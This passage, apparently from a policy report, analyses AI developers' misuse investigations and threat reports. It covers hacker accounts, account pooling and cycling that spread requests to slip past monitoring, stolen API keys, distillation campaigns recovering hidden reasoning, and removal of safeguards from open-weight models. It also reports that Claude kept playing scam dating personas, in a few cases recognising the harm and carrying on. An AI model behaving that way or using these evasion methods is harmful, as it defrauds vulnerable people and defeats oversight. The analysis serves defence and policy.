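Most of these people used Claude to make offensive tools, and few used it to move around inside a victim's network. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, emphasises that this balance shifted during the year. Use of AI to find valid accounts inside a compromised system rose by 8.9% between the first and second halves, while use for phishing fell by 8.6%.

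Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points depended on the actor, including their intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection. Another 35 depended on how much the model and the interface could help, and 30 on the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The scoring could also explain some of it, because points depend partly on how much the model can help. A more capable version of Claude might raise an account's score even if its owner asked for the same things as before. The shift towards work inside networks is better evidence of a change in behaviour because it doesn't depend on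 the score, but it is much smaller, and the median number of techniques stayed at 16 throughout.

The findings on skill matter for adversary profiles because several safety policies rank attackers by expertise. The least skilled users in the study used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. Technical sophistication had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, and so accounts for about 8% of its variation. If this holds more widely, a developer that tests mainly whether its model helps experts could overlook dangerous amateurs. But Claude graded each person's skill from their prompts and use of tools, and an expert who gave it routine tasks could easily look like a beginner.

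The number of techniques a user employed did not always reflect the risk they posed. A state-sponsored espionage group got the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. It stood out because it had built a system in which Claude carried out successive stages of an attack with little human direction, and ATT&CK has no entry for this kind of automation.

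#### Why the sample cannot give a rate of misuse

Choosing accounts for their rich detail affects every percentage in the study. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts for hacking, 9,000 of them at the first request and the other 1,000 after weeks of activity. A single blocked request reveals little about someone's methods, so the well-documented accounts would come almost entirely from the 1,000. If those were the only users who got as far as moving around inside a network, this behaviour would look far more common in the study than it was among all the banned users.

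The 67.3% is therefore the share of well-documented, banned hackers who wrote malware with Claude. It is not the share of all Claude users, or even of all malicious users, who write malware. To estimate either, researchers would need a random sample of accounts and some way to find the malicious users the detectors missed. Those users might be more careful than the ones in the study, so even the direction of the error is uncertain.

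For the same reason, the sample can't support the claim by Guru and colleagues that the number of hackers using AI is growing. The claim may well be true, but the number of accounts in the study depends on how many Anthropic caught and documented well. The study also counts each account as one actor, although some people have hundreds of accounts.

### Stolen keys, resold access and disposable accounts

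Some businesses resell access to models through accounts they run, so the account holder is not the person using the model. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and AI developers there have bought access from resellers. Anthropic found that these resellers run large networks of fraudulent accounts, including one network of more than 20,000 accounts. When Anthropic bans an account, the reseller replaces it.

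Google reported in May 2026 that state-backed groups and criminals were using similar methods. Some used software that pooled accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI behind a single connection. Others used account cycling, in which automated tools registered new accounts, passed anti-bot checks, and canceled before paying much or after exhausting a free trial.

Pooling makes monitoring harder because it spreads one user's requests over many accounts, so a summary of any single account may contain only harmless-looking fragments. It also mixes different users' requests in the same account, so a reviewer might find a student's homework next to part of a fraud. Google suggests that AI companies look for the network traces that pooling services leave, which would let them act against the whole service instead of one account at a time.

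Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude*, a Russian trade report, gives a rough indication of this market's size. It cites a calculation by the newspaper Vedomosti, based on Anthropic's stock-market filing, that users who broke the access rules brought in $1.66–2.33 billion between January and September 2026, or 5–7% of total revenue. Anthropic explained that it keeps receiving payments until it has identified and blocked these users. This is one of the few figures expressed as a share of a total, but it measures rule-breaking by revenue, so it includes harmless use, such as a programmer in Moscow building a shopping site with Claude.

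Stolen API keys, which work like passwords for software, create a different problem because the thief's requests appear to come from a legitimate customer. In March 2026, criminals compromised LiteLLM, a widely used tool that connects programs to several AI companies, and Google warned that many customers' keys could have leaked. The best clue to a stolen key is often a change in behaviour, such as sudden requests from a hospital's account for help breaking into banks. To notice the change, the developer needs a record of how the hospital usually uses its account.

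Many customers also reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Resellers spread their traffic across Anthropic's own API and these clouds, so a ban on one doesn't cut them off from the others. Catching them requires Anthropic and the cloud companies to connect their records, which is harder than searching a single set of logs.

### Privacy and the dispute over keeping logs

Developers also agree to see less of what some legitimate customers do. By default, OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but it lets approved customers exclude their prompts and the model's responses from those logs. Under its strictest arrangement, zero data retention, classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but they can't compare it with earlier requests because OpenAI no longer has them.

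Anthropic tried to close this gap with its 30-day rule for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that sophisticated attackers divide their work among sessions and accounts, so checking each interaction and discarding it immediately will miss them. This is a good argument against relying only on instant checks, but it doesn't settle who should hold the records.

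Customers objected mainly to that point. Banks, hospitals and law firms handle information they may not be allowed to show another company's staff, and they may have to notify clients and rewrite contracts when they add a firm that stores their data. Anthropic did not apply the rule to its latest Opus model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, but many businesses wanted the stronger models. On 19 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero data retention for its most advanced models.

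The two companies have since reached similar compromises. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system in which the customer either stores its own records or holds the encryption keys to them. Automated tools search for patterns across related interactions, and OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of any problem.

Anthropic began introducing its own zero data retention option on 23 November. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers must still keep 30 days of records for Mythos and Fable, but can store them in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software scans the records occasionally, for 15 minutes at a time. If it finds signs of an attack, the customer gets the details, while Anthropic gets an alert without access to the data.

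This should work well when someone has stolen a bank's key, because the bank wants to catch the thief and knows what its own employees normally do. It works much less well when the customer is the threat actor, because a criminal group's front company would receive the warning about itself, and Anthropic's investigators couldn't read the records that prompted it. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw a customer's exemption if it needs to investigate severe risks, and its staff may then read flagged content. But it promises to notify the customer in writing first, which gives a guilty customer time to leave. These arrangements also reduce what developers can publish, since studies like the one covering 832 accounts require someone to read what the users did.

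Individual users object more broadly that a conversation with a chatbot isn't very private if the company is searching it for crimes. PC Gamer relays one user's complaint that Anthropic's success in tracing accounts to particular laboratories shows how easily it could identify anybody. Peyerl replies that automation protects privacy, because the software flags very few users and staff don't need to look at everyone's chats.

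That addresses the fear of nosy employees fairly well, but it does less for people who object to the software reading everything or who worry that governments will demand the logs. Anthropic has received few government demands so far. In the second half of 2025, it received two requests for the content of conversations, covering eight accounts, and supplied data for both. It received another 20 requests for other information and supplied data for seven. These numbers predate the 30-day rule, and larger stores of records could lead to more requests.

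### Identity checks and vetted access

If accounts are easy to replace, a developer can make replacing them harder by checking who opens them. As of late 2026, Anthropic does this for some users. *Identity verification on Claude* lists a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie as requirements. For an organisation, it also lists a legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic may require the check when a user tries to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine integrity and compliance measures.

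An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can consult them, for example during an appeal, and promises not to train models on them. TechRadar found in April that some users were still worried about what would happen to their data. Honest customers and criminals alike give up some privacy, and the protection is only partial. Each new account needs another document and face, which slows account cycling, but a reseller could pay people to pass the check and hand over their logins.

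Developers can also use vetting to give trusted people more freedom. Security professionals often need to write attack code to test their own defences, and a filter can't easily distinguish this from a criminal's work. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets approved defenders continue such work when safeguards would otherwise interfere. Under another Anthropic programme, Project Glasswing, selected organisations test its most capable models on their own systems.

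In May 2025 Anthropic was similarly vetting, by hand, users who wanted exemptions from its biological weapons classifiers, checking whether their organisation was legitimate, whether they complied with its policies and how well they protected their information. The security check matters because anyone who steals an exempt laboratory's login also gets its exemption.

Checking a user's identity doesn't reveal what they intend to do. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, the five biological cases that Anthropic described in September 2026 involved working scientists, and the company could not say that they meant harm. Some had got around its regional restrictions, which a passport check might have prevented. But a scientist with a real university post in a permitted country would probably have passed that check, and Anthropic would have had to judge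 them by what they asked Claude to do.

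## Published threat reports, and who does not publish them

After investigating and closing an account, a company can keep its findings to itself, share them privately or publish them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now publish threat reports regularly. OpenAI began in February 2024 with a report on state-affiliated actors. Google followed in January 2025 and Anthropic in March 2025.

OpenAI took the practice from social media companies, which had long described the influence operations they removed. An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. In *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024), OpenAI said that years of such reporting by online platforms and independent researchers had helped its investigators, and that it was publishing its own findings to encourage the same kind of exchange.

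### The three regular series

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reports | February, May and October 2024; February, June and October 2025; February, June, August and October 2026 | January and November 2025; February, May, September and November 2026 | March, August and November 2025; September 2026 |
| Harms covered | Influence operations, scams, harassment, phishing, malware, distillation | Hacking by states and criminals, abuse of AI accounts, distillation | Hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, distillation |
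| How it describes actors | An invented operation name and a country, sometimes an organisation | State-backed or criminal groups | A numbered group, sometimes linked to a known group or company |
| Models covered | ChatGPT and models customers reach through the API | Gemini and other companies' tools | Claude |
| Usual action | Bans accounts and shares information with authorities and other companies | Disables accounts and other assets, and adjusts classifiers or the model | Bans accounts, strengthens safeguards and shares information with authorities and other companies |

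OpenAI has moved towards shorter reports. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) collected seven cases, and its next three reports covered two, one and two. Anthropic instead waited ten months after November 2025 and then published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a very long report on activity it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A long collection makes cases easier to compare, but the public learns about them late. For instance, Anthropic found a network of fraudulent dating apps in April and described it publicly in September.

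OpenAI and Anthropic also assess the effects of misuse differently. OpenAI rates influence operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, based on how far their material spreads. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that OpenAI gave its first 5 in October 2026, to a Russian operation in Latin America, because politicians in several countries had apparently commented on the operation's material.

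This rating measures reach, which may have little to do with AI. The Russian operators set up a fake research centre and recruited local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, notes that these employees seem to have produced much of the centre's material. An Iranian operation in the same report used ChatGPT to polish articles for news sites and to write social media comments. OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*. The difference probably came from the news sites' readership. OpenAI had seen something similar in February, when some posts from a single AI-generated batch got tens of thousands of views and others almost none.

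Anthropic tries to judge uplift directly, by asking how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of an operation. The answers are mostly its investigators' opinions, but the dating apps allow a rough calculation. In two weeks, personas run by Claude sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. If a paid worker could send 1,000 messages a day, the studio would have needed about 170 people working every day to send as many. This calculation estimates the labour saved, but not how much more money the victims lost than they would have lost to human scammers.

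Microsoft is harder to classify. It published its own findings alongside OpenAI's first report in 2024, but most of its threat reporting covers hackers' activity in its customers' systems, whatever tools they use. That makes its reporting a useful check on the AI developers, as one of Anthropic's cases shows.

### A police account and an espionage group

One of OpenAI's February cases began with a single ChatGPT account, which the company linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 the user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

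Other status reports described a much larger programme of "cyber special operations" against dissidents and foreign critics. The user claimed that 300 operators worked on it in one province and listed more than 100 tactics, including forged documents and false complaints designed to get critics' social media accounts closed. The user also claimed that teams in the province had tried three models they could run themselves: DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this.

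OpenAI banned the account and publicly listed hashtags, a website and some social media accounts that other investigators could look up. It did not name the user, the police unit or the model version, referring only to ChatGPT. It also did not estimate uplift, which would have been difficult because the user seems to have relied on other models for most of the work.

OpenAI looked for the campaign's effects. Its investigators found the anti-Takaichi hashtag on several platforms, but the most popular image they found on the art site Pixiv had only 108 views. By the user's own count, fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms got over 300 shares or comments. The harassment may have done more damage than the propaganda. The user described targeting dissidents' families and mental health, and OpenAI found that one critic's X account had been restricted and that other accounts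 were impersonating the critic.

The actor Anthropic calls GTG-20006 used AI much more directly. GTG stands for "generative threat group", Anthropic's term for an actor it has seen abusing AI. Anthropic describes this one as a Russian espionage operation and says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state hacking group. The operators targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and makers of drone components.

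The group used AI at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected their malware, AI agents rebuilt it until the product no longer detected it. The human operators intervened mainly to refine the agents' instructions. Anthropic says that its hacking cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but doesn't specify which versions this group used. Anthropic disrupted the activity and published indicators of compromise.

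Anthropic bases its estimate of uplift in this case on speed. Defenders used to set a spy agency back by detecting its tools, because the agency then had to build new ones. If the agency can use AI to rebuild a tool before the next detection, the burden shifts to the defender. This is plausible, but Anthropic qualifies it with the words "at least in theory" and gives no figures for how long the group took to rebuild its malware before and after it adopted AI, so the size of the effect is unknown.

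When Google traced criminals from their AI-written attack code, it had no prompts to read or account to ban, so it could say less about the criminals' plans. Google Threat Intelligence Group's November 2026 report again covered other companies' tools as well as Gemini.

### What the other developers publish

Meta, xAI, Mistral, Amazon, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and the other major developers have no series on misuse of their own models that is as well known as these three. Any of them may still have described a case in a blog post or a local-language notice that few people noticed.

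Meta has plenty of experience investigating threat actors. In August 2023 it attributed Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese influence operation, to people associated with Chinese law enforcement, and OpenAI drew on that work in its own investigation. But Meta was reporting on accounts that spread propaganda through its social networks. Such a report can cover AI-generated posts on Facebook without showing who misused a Llama or Muse model to write them. A report on misuse of Llama would need evidence from the companies that host the model or from people who found it used in an attack.

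Cost could explain some of the gaps, since a threat report requires investigators, linguists and lawyers, whom a small company may not employ. Companies may also be reluctant to admit that their product helped a criminal. Both explanations are speculative, and the second applies equally to Anthropic and OpenAI, which do publish reports.

### Open weights and hosted services

A company that releases both open-weight and closed models could report misuse of either. OpenAI's cases from June, August and October 2026 all began with ChatGPT accounts. A case about a private copy of gpt-oss would have to begin elsewhere, perhaps with a victim or a company hosting the model.

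Evidence about open-weight models sometimes reaches OpenAI by accident. Nimmo and colleagues reported in October 2025 that threat actors increasingly used several models for one operation. The Chinese police user fits that pattern. OpenAI learned about the locally run DeepSeek and Qwen models only because the user described them in documents they were editing with ChatGPT. If the police teams had run gpt-oss and also used it to edit the documents, OpenAI would have learned nothing. The lack of reported gpt-oss misuse is therefore very weak evidence that none occurs.

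What OpenAI sees also depends on which actors choose ChatGPT. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, both probably Chinese, that used ChatGPT even though Chinese open-weight models were available to them. OpenAI said it could not tell why. Perhaps they thought ChatGPT wrote better English. Both groups had to use virtual private networks (VPNs) to hide their location, because OpenAI doesn't offer its models in China. Actors who choose open-weight models instead don't appear in OpenAI's records, and they may be more careful than those who use ChatGPT.

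Google is better placed than OpenAI to find misuse of its own open weights because its Mandiant investigators could find malware that runs Gemma on a victim's computers. They would also find malware that runs Llama or Qwen, so what they see depends more on who hires them than on who made the model.

The missing-logs explanation is much weaker for developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, because both run hosted services. The most detailed public evidence of how some of their customers behave comes from Anthropic, which says that both companies secretly forwarded some customer requests to Claude, where Anthropic could read them.

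One user, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, believed they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. The user loaded footage of one individual from surveillance cameras across Chengdu and asked whether the individual was behaving abnormally. Engineers using DeepSeek built a tool for a Chinese police bureau that compared people's movements with police records. Another DeepSeek user worked with data from an agency linked to the Russian defence ministry and exposed working passwords for a government database.

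If Anthropic's account is correct, these requests passed through Moonshot's and DeepSeek's systems first, and Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges. The companies could have investigated the requests, but they may not have considered them misuse. A Chinese police bureau is an ordinary government customer for a Chinese company, and the company would take a serious political risk by publishing a case study about the bureau. OpenAI and Anthropic face no such risk when they write about China, Russia or Iran, and they don't offer their services in China or Russia.

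A threat report therefore reflects its publisher's laws and politics as well as its logs. This applies to the American reports too, though their cases are not limited to US adversaries. Anthropic's September report includes a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, and OpenAI's February report includes scam centres in Cambodia. A Chinese developer could publish a similar fraud case without offending its government, so politics alone is a weak reason to publish nothing.

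### Notable cases and missing totals

Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) calls its cases a sample. Neither company picked its cases at random, so counting the cases in a report won't show which countries or crimes are most common.

OpenAI and Anthropic emphasize different kinds of misuse in their reports, and the published cases do not show why. Of the 12 cases in OpenAI's four main reports of 2026, nine are influence operations. Anthropic's September report begins with hacking and ends with distillation by rival laboratories. Propagandists may prefer ChatGPT, and hackers may prefer Claude, which many programmers use. But OpenAI may also employ more people who know how to trace propaganda.

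Missing totals make trends uncertain too. Anthropic writes that autonomous attacks have spread to every class of actor it investigated, which can be true even if such attacks remain a tiny share of misuse. Its study of 832 banned accounts used a larger sample, but Anthropic also selected those accounts.

The reports can be defended as closer to medical case studies than to surveys, since a single well-documented case is enough to establish that something can happen. For example, GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal actor that had previously attacked hotel booking platforms, went after about thirty AI companies in four days. Anthropic says the actor wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and never got it. A security manager at an AI company needs to know that this happened, even without a figure for how many criminals have tried.

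Developers could easily add some figures to their reports, such as the number of accounts in each case and the time between first misuse and ban. CNA noted that OpenAI's October 2026 report did not include the number of accounts for either operation. That number would have helped readers distinguish a large organisation from two people with a few logins. Publishing it would probably reveal little to the operators, who already know how many accounts they lost.

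### Checking the reports from outside

Threat reports usually combine public traces, such as websites and social media posts, with prompts and account data. The prompts and account data often connect the traces to an actor, but only the company can check them.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the company banned ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed research body that claimed to be in Israel and published a "sovereignty index" favourable to Russia. Investigators found that 34 of the 36 articles they checked on the institute's website were copied from elsewhere, some credited to the wrong people. One article about migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. Readers can repeat most of this work with a search engine.

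The Russian connection is harder to check. OpenAI's evidence was partly that the users wrote in Russian and asked ChatGPT to hide signs of their language. It also found the phrase "the Svetofor coalition" on the website, apparently from a machine translation of the Slavic word for a traffic light. The phrase suggests a Slavic-speaking author, but it doesn't identify a government or an employer. OpenAI acknowledged that real people in Israel might also have represented the institute, and that it didn't know what connection they had to the Russian operators.

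The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* gives an outside account of the case. The institute had issued an angry statement disputing the newspaper Le Monde's coverage of OpenAI's findings. No person was named on the statement, and it didn't address the fact that UNICEF, the UN children's agency, had denied being the institute's partner. This is good evidence that the institute misrepresented itself, but it doesn't show who was paying for the operation.

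Much of the private evidence consists of what the actors wrote about themselves, and they have reasons to exaggerate. The Chinese police user was drafting status reports, so the large numbers of staff and tactics may reflect what a superior wanted to read. According to CNA, the Russian operators in Latin America asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for even if they had played no part in them. The Cambodian scammers' messages suggested that they were contacting hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI warned that it could not verify either figure.

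OpenAI deserves credit for these warnings, but readers have to keep them in mind when a summary presents an operator's boast as a finding. Evidence from another company that saw a different part of the same operation is more helpful. In July 2026, two months before Anthropic described GTG-20006, Microsoft published a report on one of the methods the group had used to steal data and deliver malware. Microsoft's evidence supports Anthropic's account of the method, but it would have to include traces of Claude to support Anthropic's account of how much AI contributed.

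### Indicators of compromise

Anthropic's November 2025 report described a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used Claude to carry out attacks autonomously. Security researchers criticised the report for leaving out indicators of compromise, such as the attackers' web domains. With a list of those domains, a bank could search its own records to find out whether the attackers had reached it, and a researcher could look for other victims and test whether the campaign was as large as Anthropic claimed.

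Anthropic's September 2026 report does better by including indicators for several cases, including GTG-20006. For the dating apps, it lists web domains, a network address, app package names and brand names, and describes how the apps avoided detection during store reviews. Anthropic sent some other indicators, such as the identities of the apps' publishers, directly to Apple and Google, which can remove the apps from their stores.

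A group that automatically rebuilds its malware after each detection, as Anthropic's findings describe, can make an indicator such as a published file fingerprint useless within days. Domains and working methods may stay useful for longer. Indicators can confirm that a server existed and that malware came from it, but they can't show what the AI did. The evidence that Claude wrote the malware remains in Anthropic's logs.

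A company may also have good reasons to delay. If it publishes a list that includes a server police are still watching, the operators will abandon that server. Anthropic and OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by giving full evidence to a few independent researchers under confidentiality agreements and letting them publish their conclusions.

### Commercial motives

OpenAI's June 2026 report is the clearest example of a company investigating something in which it had a financial interest. One of the two groups of accounts it investigated had produced posts blaming data centres, which OpenAI depends on, for higher electricity bills. The other was connected to accounts on X that claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked, which OpenAI called entirely false. OpenAI also described its mission as building "democratic AI" and compared the Chinese campaign to earlier ones against Western mining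 companies.

PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* (2026) said in its headline that the operation had "achieved basically nothing". OpenAI had said much the same in its report, which put the activity in the lowest category on the Breakout Scale and found no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own accounts. OpenAI also said the operators were exploiting existing public concerns.

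The finding that Chinese operators wrote such posts is fairly well supported. The greater risk is that readers will use it to dismiss Americans who oppose a data centre for their own reasons. Some of the posts linked to legitimate news about electricity prices, and that news is no less accurate because covert accounts shared it.

Anthropic's report also contains findings that are convenient for the company. It says that none of its misuse cases involved the Fable or Mythos models, apart from one distillation case, and that Z.ai gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Fable because the safeguards were too good. Customers who read this may conclude that the most expensive models are the safest. The report might be right, but outside confirmation would be most valuable for these claims.

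Anthropic also published material that makes it look bad. When Claude played dating-app personas, it stayed in character in nearly all of the conversations Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress. In a few cases Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning and carried on anyway. Anthropic's biological classifiers let research on novel toxins through largely unimpeded. Anthropic explained that it had designed them to block known weapons, and used the cases to argue for restricting the most capable biological models to vetted users. A company that wanted only publicity would probably have left out the distressed users, so these admissions make the rest of the report somewhat more credible.

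### The distillation accusations

The conflict of interest is greatest when the alleged threat actor is a competitor. Distillation is a normal training method, but Anthropic objects to what it calls illicit distillation, a large, covert campaign to copy a model's abilities without permission. Between February and September 2026, it disrupted campaigns that it attributed to seven Chinese companies, in addition to its first accusations in February. It gave them the same kind of GTG numbers it gives spies and criminals.

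It published counts of exchanges (a request and Claude's response) for five of the companies. The counts cover different periods, so the last column gives daily averages, assuming that "May to July" means all 92 days.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
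| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Alibaba ranks first in both total and daily average. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. Anthropic may have picked DeepSeek's busiest two-week period, in which case the true difference in daily averages would be smaller.

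According to Anthropic, Alibaba's operators made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer and used the results to train several versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. A model's reasoning is especially useful for training because it contains steps that the final answer omits. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to recover reasoning that Claude was supposed to keep hidden, and that they gave some of their own customers Claude's answers while claiming they came from Kimi or DeepSeek models.

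The totals cover more than stolen reasoning. Over ten days in June, Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges to Z.ai and saw about 770,000 pass through the tool that cleaned up Claude's reasoning. Z.ai also used Claude for other work, such as grading answers and writing training tasks. Alibaba also used it for ordinary engineering. Measuring how much Claude contributed to a rival's model would require knowing how many exchanges entered its training data, which Anthropic can't observe.

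The companies used some of the same resellers, which complicates attribution. Anthropic found that some accounts in one of Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic says it is highly confident in its attributions to specific laboratories, but readers can't see how it divided the traffic among them.

The evidence against individual companies also varies in strength. Anthropic says that MiniMax used a shell company to run a reselling service that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and infers that it set up the service to collect training data. A simpler commercial explanation is that people in China can already buy Chinese models openly, so a reseller would stock the American ones they can't get. MiniMax could also have collected the data, but the list of models is weak evidence that it did. The suggestion that Xiaomi may have extended a free trial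 to gather material for distillation rests heavily on timing.

OpenAI has made similar accusations. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort, first seen in early July 2026, to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reported that in November OpenAI attributed some attempts on its models to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot. OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

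A conclusion is more convincing when two companies reach it from separate logs. But OpenAI competes with the same Chinese laboratories, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that it shares indicators with other AI providers, so the two companies' investigators may have worked partly from common leads.

Both companies present distillation as a safety problem. OpenAI argues in *Combatting adversarial distillation* that a student model can learn a teacher's hacking skills without learning to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic reports from its own research that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. If the student's developer then publishes the weights, nobody can monitor every copy.

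OpenAI tested part of this argument. It trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive security, one with the teacher's exact reasoning and the other with only what a normal user would see, including summaries of the reasoning. After the first round of training, the student trained on the exact reasoning usually did better. After further training, OKdiario reports, it stayed ahead only when it could use the most computing power tested, and did worse than the other student with less.

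This result is modest support for hiding a model's reasoning. It doesn't measure how dangerous distillation is overall, because OpenAI only compared students trained on two kinds of output from the teacher. The students trained on ordinary answers could matter more in practice, since a developer can't hide those answers from its customers.

The safety and commercial arguments also support the same policy, stronger controls on Chinese access. Anthropic and OpenAI would lose money to a cheaper copy of their models even if the copy were perfectly safe, so the controls would protect their sales as well as the public. This overlap is a reason to ask for more evidence, particularly before governments act on the accusations. Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek hold the best evidence, because their training records would show how much of the data came from Claude.

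## Tracing misuse of open-weight models without usage records

When someone misuses a model on their own computer, no company has a record of the prompts or an account to close. Investigators have to work from what people publish and what attackers leave behind, such as modified models, unprotected servers, malware and traces of break-ins. Most of this evidence shows only that someone could misuse a model.

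Images are the main exception. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The images themselves are evidence of the crime, so investigators can recognise the misuse without seeing a prompt. By contrast, a phishing email or a computer program may look much the same whether a person or a model wrote it.

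### Modified models on public repositories

Many people who remove a model's safeguards publish the result on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and advertise the change so that others can find it. For 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), researchers searched the site for telltale words, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything 15 prolific accounts had published. They then used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results.

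The search found 3,471 models whose makers had deliberately removed safeguards, all published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also found 8,164 compressed copies, which are smaller files that run on ordinary computers. That is an average of about 2.4 copies per original. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one account's 192 originals, or more than nine each, while the remaining originals averaged fewer than two.

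These copies make a modified model hard to withdraw, because they remain when the original is deleted. Three accounts made 52% of them, so 10a Labs suggests that acting against a few accounts would affect supply more than acting against the many people who make the originals. One of the three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models. 10a Labs reports that downstream copies survive but doesn't count them. Another of the three had published more than 26,000 models, nearly all ordinary, so closing that account would mostly hurt people uninvolved in misuse.

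Removing safeguards has also become easier. In late 2025 a programmer released a tool that does it with a single command, and the number of new original models with safeguards removed rose from about 89 a month to about 338. A developer's adversary profile is therefore outdated if it assumes that only specialists can remove safeguards.

10a Labs searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, to see what people build with these models. It found 1,643 applications that used or recommended one, and classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious. That category covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that exploits the lack of safeguards. Only nine were dedicated malware generators. One GitHub user offered both a hacking assistant and a malware generator that ran on a modified version of Mistral's Mixtral model. The code shows what its author wanted to sell or show off, but not whether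 anyone has used it in an attack.

General chatbots were the largest group of applications, at 37%. Many of the others, such as network security tools, could serve either attackers or defenders.

A scan like this misses anyone who removes a model's safeguards and keeps it private, which is what a careful criminal or an intelligence service would probably do. 10a Labs also left out Chinese sites such as ModelScope and Gitee, and nobody checked GPT-5's classifications by hand, so their error rate is unknown. Two 2025 studies that 10a Labs cites counted 8,608 and about 11,000 uncensored models, using different methods. All three counts are in the thousands. In the study that counted 8,608, the models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so a model that its maker calls uncensored may still refuse quite often.

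### Terms of use that disappear in copying

A licence that forbids certain uses could in principle help outsiders recognise misuse, but most of the popular models don't have one. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the top 500 models and found that 61.4% had permissive licences, which do not allow limits on use. Another 17.8% had custom licences with a use policy, and Google's Gemma models, which made up 3.4%, had a separate policy.

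In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether restrictions on use survive when people modify a model and publish the result. They collected the records of 2.14 million Hugging Face repositories in October 2025 and worked out which models came from which. They then traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 models that had such restrictions. The descendants were up to ten steps removed from the original, where a step might be fine-tuning a model, compressing it or merging it with another.

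Visible restrictions had a half-life of 1.31 steps. On the fitted curve, the share of descendants that still show them after h steps is 2^(−h/1.31), or about 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. Software licence restrictions lasted better in a collection of Python packages, where they weakened over the first two steps but then levelled off. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to programs listing the packages they depend on in a machine-readable form. Fine-tuning a model doesn't carry its licence over, so the terms stay visible only if the next publisher chooses to restate them.

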